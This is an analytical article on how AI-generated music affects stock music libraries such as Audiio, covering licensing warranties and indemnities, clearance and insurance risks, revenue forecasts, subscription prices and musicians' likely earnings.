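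Castle compares generated tracks with samples, short extracts from older recordings that producers reuse in new songs. A supervisor can clear a sample because she can find out who owns the recording and the composition and pay them. She can't tell which recordings influenced a song from Suno, so she has nobody to ask. Castle is right about the uncertainty, but the comparison makes generated music seem riskier than it is. Unlike a sample, which contains part of somebody's recording, a generated song may contain no protected part of any earlier song, and then nobody needs to give permission. However, the supervisor can't prove this to a cautious broadcaster.

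A television production needs a cue sheet that lists each piece of music with its composer and publisher, so that royalties reach the right people. A fully AI-generated track has no composer to list. Soundstripe warns that an inaccurate cue sheet can create copyright liability later, even when the original licence was valid, so a supervisor who invents a name is taking a risk.

Productions also buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a film infringes someone's rights, and distributors often require it. Interspace Music's *AI-Generated Tracks Create Chain-of-Title Crisis for Music Supervisors* reports that insurers increasingly exclude AI-generated content unless the production can document a rigorous clearance process. This is plausible, because undocumented risks are hard for insurers to price. But the article closely follows Castle's argument, and insurers' own policies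 would be much better evidence. Insurance coverage will rarely be an issue for a wedding video or a YouTube tutorial.

### What the contracts promise

A buyer who can't investigate a track depends on the seller's promises. In a warranty, the seller states that something is true, for example that it has the right to license the music. An indemnity is a promise to pay the buyer's legal costs if the music infringes someone's rights. A liability cap limits how much the seller will pay.

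| Company | Assurance about the music | Who bears a copyright claim | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiio | "original and safe", in Read's letter | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Artlist, for its catalogue | "Best efforts" to check that tracks are legally available | No indemnity in the Pro License, which is also subject to separate terms of use | Customers must stop using a track if told to |
| Suno | No warranty that copyright exists in the output | Users agree to indemnify Suno | The greater of six months' payments or $100 |
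| ElevenLabs | No warranty that output carries a watermark | Unconfirmed | Permitted media depend on the customer's plan |

Suno's terms are the harshest of those in the table. ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, a summary from June 2026, reports that Suno also excludes indirect and consequential losses and sends disputes to individual arbitration. A subscriber who paid $10 a month could recover at most $100, because six months of payments come to only $60. Users also indemnify Suno, rather than the reverse, promising in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces to "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless Suno". Suno changed its terms in September, so these details may be out of date.

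Artlist offers both catalogue music and AI tools, so its licence shows how one company treats the two. Artlist says it makes its best efforts to verify catalogue tracks but admits that "things happen" and that a track might violate someone's rights. It doesn't guarantee that AI output will be "original, non-infringing", and leaves customers to check. This suggests that Artlist is more willing to vouch for work whose origin it knows, though the comparison is indirect because the AI tools named in the licence make voiceovers, footage and images rather than music.

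Large customers can get better protection. *What is Indemnification?* (Aldredge, 2024) describes Soundstripe's indemnity as part of its enterprise plan. Soundstripe advises large companies to accept no indemnity cap below $1 million and to check whether the indemnity covers settlements as well as legal fees. It also warns that some sellers withdraw the indemnity if the customer loops or cuts the music. That exclusion would be far too broad for an editor, who can hardly use library music without cutting it.

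People working for a customer may not be covered either. Audiosocket's *Small Business License Agreement* defines sublicensees as the people or companies a customer identifies when buying the licence, so an agency that hires a freelance editor after that should check whether the licence covers them.

### An advert with a generated track

Suppose a small agency makes an advert for a furniture chain, and its contract with the chain requires human-made music. The agency licenses a piano track from a library that advertises its whole catalogue as human-made. Six weeks after the advert first appears, the musician admits he generated the track from a prompt. The agency spends $3,000 on a replacement and a new edit, and the chain loses $10,000 in advertising slots it can't use in the meantime.

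Nobody has necessarily infringed a copyright. The chain can still demand its $10,000 from the agency for breaking their contract, which would leave the agency $13,000 out of pocket. An indemnity against copyright claims wouldn't help, because nobody has made such a claim. The agency needs a warranty in the library's licence that people made the music. If the library made that promise only in marketing emails, the agency would have to argue that the emails formed part of the deal or misled it, and the licence might exclude such statements. The library could try to recover what it paid from the musician, but he may not have the money.

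The sums could be much larger if the melody also closely resembles an existing song. Its publisher could sue both the agency and the chain, because American copyright law doesn't excuse people who infringe by mistake. If the publisher had registered the song in time, a court could award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of financial loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Suppose the agency spends $40,000 on lawyers and then settles for $20,000. If the library's indemnity covers legal fees and settlements up to $1 million, the library would pay the whole $60,000. Without an indemnity, the agency and the chain might have to pay nearly all of it.

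The agency would be in a worse position if it had generated the track itself. Under Suno's June terms, with a $10 subscription, it could recover at most $100 of the $60,000, and Suno might also ask it to pay Suno's legal costs. The agency would also have known that the music wasn't human-made, so it couldn't blame anyone else for breaking its contract with the chain.

If a rival furniture shop copied the piano track, neither the agency nor the library could stop it under American copyright law, because no person wrote the music. The agency would lose little, since its non-exclusive licence never prevented the rival from using the same track. The library would lose a sale it had no right to make. If the agency's insurer questioned the original clearance, the library's assurance would at least help show that the agency had acted honestly.

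Audiio's customers can't tell from Read's letter whether the company would pay any of these costs. An agency that needs human-made music should ask Audiio to warrant in the licence that its tracks are human-made, and to agree to cover the cost of replacing any that aren't.

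## Who gains and who loses money

Audiio's policy keeps AI-generated tracks from competing with its musicians in its catalogue, but customers can still cancel their subscriptions and generate music themselves. Whether the policy protects musicians' income therefore depends mostly on how many customers stay, and customers for background music are hard to keep.

### Why background music is easier to replace

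A video editor usually wants a certain mood and length and a licence that covers the job, and rarely cares who made the music, whereas someone waiting for a favourite singer's new album won't accept a similar one from a model. Music Industry How To's *Audiio Review 2026* lists Audiio's search filters, which include mood, genre, instrument, duration, tempo and "build", meaning how the music rises towards a crescendo. An editor who picks "hopeful", "acoustic", "ascending" and 90 beats per minute could use nearly the same words to prompt an AI music generator.

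Famous songs are much safer from AI competition, because advertisers who license them are paying for the memories people attach to them. A new track has no such memories, whether a person or AI made it. But Read describes the music on Audiio as "hidden gems", so most viewers won't recognise the songs.

Libraries like Audiio were once the cheap substitute themselves. The owner of Gothic Storm, a label that makes music for film and television, wrote in Sound on Sound that agents abroad saw royalty-free libraries as a rising threat. These libraries had started with small video producers and were moving into the higher end of the market. Music generators could move up the market in the same way.

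### The 2024 forecast

The best-known forecast of the damage comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, a confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. CISAC published the forecast on 4 December 2024 with *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024). PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) predicted that fully AI-generated music would account for about 60% of music libraries' revenue and about 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028. PMP Strategy expected business customers to switch to AI music mainly to cut costs. The 60% appears to be rounded from 57%, the study's estimate for all business uses, including music in shops and on social media.

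The consultants interviewed about 50 people from the music and audiovisual industries between July and September 2024 and held workshops with collecting societies. They projected the size of each part of the market to 2028, then estimated how much of it AI-generated music would take. These estimates were informed guesses about how customers would behave, and some of the people who helped check them represent creators who stand to lose. Those are reasons to compare the estimates with what has happened since, though they don't make the estimates wrong.

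PMP Strategy also predicted that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue, or €4 billion, at risk in 2028. This is compared with what creators would have earned that year without generative AI, so their income could grow and still fall 24% short. The figure covers only money that passes through collecting societies, such as royalties from television broadcasts. It excludes the licence fees that a library shares with its musicians, so the 24% does not apply to Audiio's payments.

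PMP Strategy's forecast that AI-generated music would take about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 was probably about ten times too high. In August 2026, *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reported that such music made up a third of new uploads but less than 0.5% of listening, and royalties largely follow plays. Its share would need to grow roughly fortyfold in two years to reach 20% in 2028.

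This is weaker evidence against the forecast for libraries, because listeners choose the songs on a streaming service but not the music in an advert. There seems to be no published figure for generated music's share of library revenue. The nearest evidence is a 2026 survey of 1,003 American video creators, musicians and marketers by Berklee, a music college. *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* reports that 32.7% had used AI-generated music as the final track in something they published. Generated music is clearly in use, but the figure includes anyone who has done this once, and Adobe, which sells a music generator, supported the survey.

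Studios that make music for clients report more direct losses. According to CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026), some firms said project budgets had fallen by up to 60% as AI became more common in music and voiceovers. The 60% figure describes the worst cases, and some of the lost money was for voice work rather than music.

*The Sound of Success* (2026), from the market research company Arizton, is more optimistic. It predicts that the stock music market will grow from $1.45 billion in 2024 to $2.40 billion in 2030. Even if this is right, musicians could still lose money. At that rate of growth, the market would be worth about $2.03 billion in 2028. If generated music took 60% of it, about $0.81 billion would remain for human-made music, 44% less than in 2024, assuming people made nearly all stock music then. The two forecasts don't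 contradict each other, though they may define the market differently.

### What a customer saves

An Audiio customer page describes its plans but gives no prices. Music Industry How To and Freelance Video Collective both list the Pro plan at $199 a year and the lifetime music membership at $299. These prices may be out of date, since the Music Industry How To review has 2026 in its title but mentions a playlist called "Best of 2021". No Film School reported the same $199 price when the Pro plan launched, about a year after the platform opened.

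Suno's cheapest paid plan, also called Pro, costs $10 a month or $96 a year, according to a June 2026 price check by Tech Jack Solutions. It allows up to 500 songs a month. Premier costs $288 a year and allows up to 2,000 a month. Both plans include commercial rights to new songs. The table compares these plans with those of Audiio and two other libraries, Soundstripe and Epidemic Sound, for a freelancer who makes twelve videos a year. Epidemic Sound's price is from May 2025.

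| Plan | Price per year | Price per video |
|---|---|---|
| Audiio Pro | $199 | $16.58 |
| Epidemic Sound Pro | $203.88 | $16.99 |
| Soundstripe Pro | $239 | $19.92 |
| Suno Pro | $96 | $8.00 |
| Suno Premier | $288 | $24.00 |

The freelancer would save $103 a year by choosing Suno Pro over Audiio, or about $8.60 a video. If she values her time at $40 an hour, the saving on each video is worth 13 minutes of work. It probably matters less than which service gets her a usable track faster, and the weaker legal promises that come with Suno's songs.

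The saving is larger for someone who needs music only once. Soundstripe's licences for a single song start at $49 for personal use and $1,249 for use in all media, while a month of Suno Pro costs $10. An editor whose video software already includes a music generator could also save more, the whole $199, because she may pay nothing extra for the music. These built-in generators are probably a bigger danger to Audiio than Suno's price.

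### What a musician might earn

Audiio does not appear to have published what it pays musicians, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 10,000 subscribers pay $199 a year, and Audiio divides half of the money equally among 1,000 musicians:

10,000 × $199 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = $995

Each musician would earn about $1,000 a year. An equal split is unlikely, though, because editors use some songs far more than others. If the 100 most popular musicians received half of the payments, they would earn $4,975 each and the other 900 would average about $553.

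Musicians may also get less than half. Audiosocket usually keeps 75% of the licence fee, though it has offered an even split to musicians in its premium catalogue. A 25% share would lower the average in the invented example to about $498. Cinephonix, another library, pays composers half of each download fee but no advance. Uppbeat pools subscriptions with other revenue and pays artists for each download. Musicians may also receive broadcast royalties.

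The real number of subscribers could be much higher than 10,000. If all 100,000 filmmakers that Read counts in Audiio's community paid for Pro, the average would be $9,950. Audiio's staff size also suggests that 10,000 is too low. In the example, the company keeps $995,000, or about $62,000 for each of the 16 employees that Built In lists, before spending on marketing or software. A company of that size would probably need more subscribers, a larger share of the money or a good income from big advertising licences.

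In the same example, if Audiio accepted generated tracks and they received 20% of the payments, the average musician's income would fall from $995 to $796. A human-only policy would prevent that loss, but only if subscribers stayed. If 30% of them left because they wanted generated music as well, the musicians would keep their whole share of a smaller pool and average about $697, less than if Audiio had accepted the generated tracks and kept its subscribers.

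More generally, let g be the share of payments that generated tracks would take, and let c be the net share of subscribers lost because of the refusal. The refusal helps musicians as a group when c is smaller than g, and helps them even more if the promise attracts enough new customers to make c negative. Nobody outside Audiio can estimate either number yet. Epidemic Sound may soon have a good estimate of g if it launches generated audio beside its human-made catalogue.

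### Job cuts at a growing company

Job cuts at a music library are a poor measure of demand for music, as Artlist's case shows. The company, which sells AI tools as well as music, put about 200 of its 500 jobs under review after hiring 120 people in 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Artlist plans to cut 200 jobs as it shifts to AI-focused model*. Artlist had recently passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, up 50% in a year. It said it was moving to an "AI-native operating model" with a flatter and faster organisation. The number of people who lost their jobs is unconfirmed.

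Artlist cut jobs while its sales were rising quickly, so the cuts don't suggest that customers no longer wanted its music. The company said it was changing how its staff work. Epidemic Sound also said that money wasn't the reason for its cuts. Most musicians in a library's catalogue aren't employees, so a library could replace half its staff with software without changing what it pays its musicians.

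Artlist's growth isn't good evidence of demand for human-made music. Its subscribers may be paying for its AI tools, and Ynetnews doesn't break down the revenue by product. A library can therefore prosper while its musicians earn less. Audiio has much less to gain from a similar reorganisation, since cutting 40% of its 16 staff would remove about six people.

The companies that sell AI music generators are growing quickly. MIDiA Research's *The future of the music creator economy* estimates that the number of people using generators each month nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. The number who pay doubled in 2025, while fewer people bought traditional music software, according to Mulligan (2026), in *Why the music industry needs to learn to live with AI*. Suno was valued at $5.4 billion in June 2026, according to The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took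 Their Message*. But many of the new users make music for fun, so their subscriptions don't necessarily replace library licences.

CISAC describes the growth of AI companies as a "transfer of value" from creators. PMP Strategy's forecast only partly fits that description. The firm expected AI music services to earn €4 billion in 2028, the same amount that it expected creators to lose, but the services' total includes software that helps musicians edit and master their own work. Customers will also keep some of the money that creators lose. For example, a furniture shop that used to pay $200 for a song and now pays $10 saves $190.

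### A premium or a shrinking niche

Human-made music could become something that customers pay extra for, as some do for handmade furniture. There is some evidence for this. The German listeners would pay less for a song once they knew it was AI-generated, and Campaign Brief's *Sound+Music in 2026* (2026), which features Australian advertising-music firms, argues that competent audio is getting easier to make and distinctive audio more valuable. Jennifer Taunton, who runs the music supervision company Level Two, said that clients had become more cost-conscious but still wanted something distinctive and memorable. These firms sell human judgement, so we would expect them to think it is worth more. They also work on advertising campaigns, where music is often a small part of the budget and a forgettable tune can waste the rest.

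So far, library prices don't show a premium for excluding generated music. If the reviews are right, Audiio Pro costs what it did at launch, so it has become cheaper after inflation. Its price is close to Epidemic Sound's, although only Audiio has promised never to sell generated music. In the invented example, if Audiio lost 30% of its subscribers, it would have to charge each remaining one about $284 to keep paying each musician $995. Many of those subscribers could get human-made music from another library for less.

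The other possibility is that generated music takes the routine work and leaves human-made music with a shrinking niche. The Singapore budgets, the Berklee survey and the low prices of generators all suggest this. Mulligan expects AI to "increasingly displace" human music without replacing it. The strongest evidence against this possibility is how little people listen to generated music on streaming services, but that evidence applies least to music for video.

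Both outcomes are likely, in different parts of the market. An agency with a national campaign will probably keep paying well for a song that stands out, while someone making a software tutorial will take whatever is quick and cheap. Audiio sells to both. The sync business it hired Brett Byrd to lead could earn a premium, but Audiio's subscriptions compete directly with AI music generators. Musicians who write pleasant but interchangeable instrumentals will probably lose the most.

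Audiio could survive in a small niche, because a company with 16 employees doesn't need a large share of the market. Its lifetime memberships may be a bigger problem than a small market share. A lifetime membership costs $299, about as much as eighteen months of Pro. Members who have paid it have no financial reason to leave for Suno, but they also bring in no more money. Audiio says it adds 200 to 300 songs a month, and money from new customers has to fund those additions. New filmmakers are the most likely to start with an AI music generator instead. Audiio hasn't published how many of its customers are lifetime members.
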